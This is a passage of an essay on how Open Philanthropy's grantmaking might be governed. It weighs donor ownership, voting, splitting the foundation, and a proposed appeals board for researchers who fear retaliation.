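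A commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors' money* called the title "pretty inaccurate" because people who gave up higher pay to work for the movement had in effect contributed too. This is a fair moral reason to consult them, but it gives them no legal right to a foundation's money. Another reader expected democratic institutions to be worse than the existing ones but still wanted to try them alongside those, since each might fund good work that the other missed.

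Voting might not have helped the centers much, because an unusual center would have needed broad support rather than one enthusiastic supporter. FHI got started with one such supporter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund still works that way. Moskovitz feared that voters would favor popular causes such as climate change over neglected ones. Splitting Open Philanthropy into several bodies would have given a rejected center somewhere else to apply, but all of them would still have spent the same couple's money.

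Moskovitz also said that he didn't like being responsible for these decisions, and he suggested a smaller reform, an appeals board to hear complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy would keep the formal power to decide but would have strong reasons to accept the board's findings. A researcher who feared losing a grant for criticizing the field could have complained to the board, but there is no sign that Open Philanthropy ever set one up.
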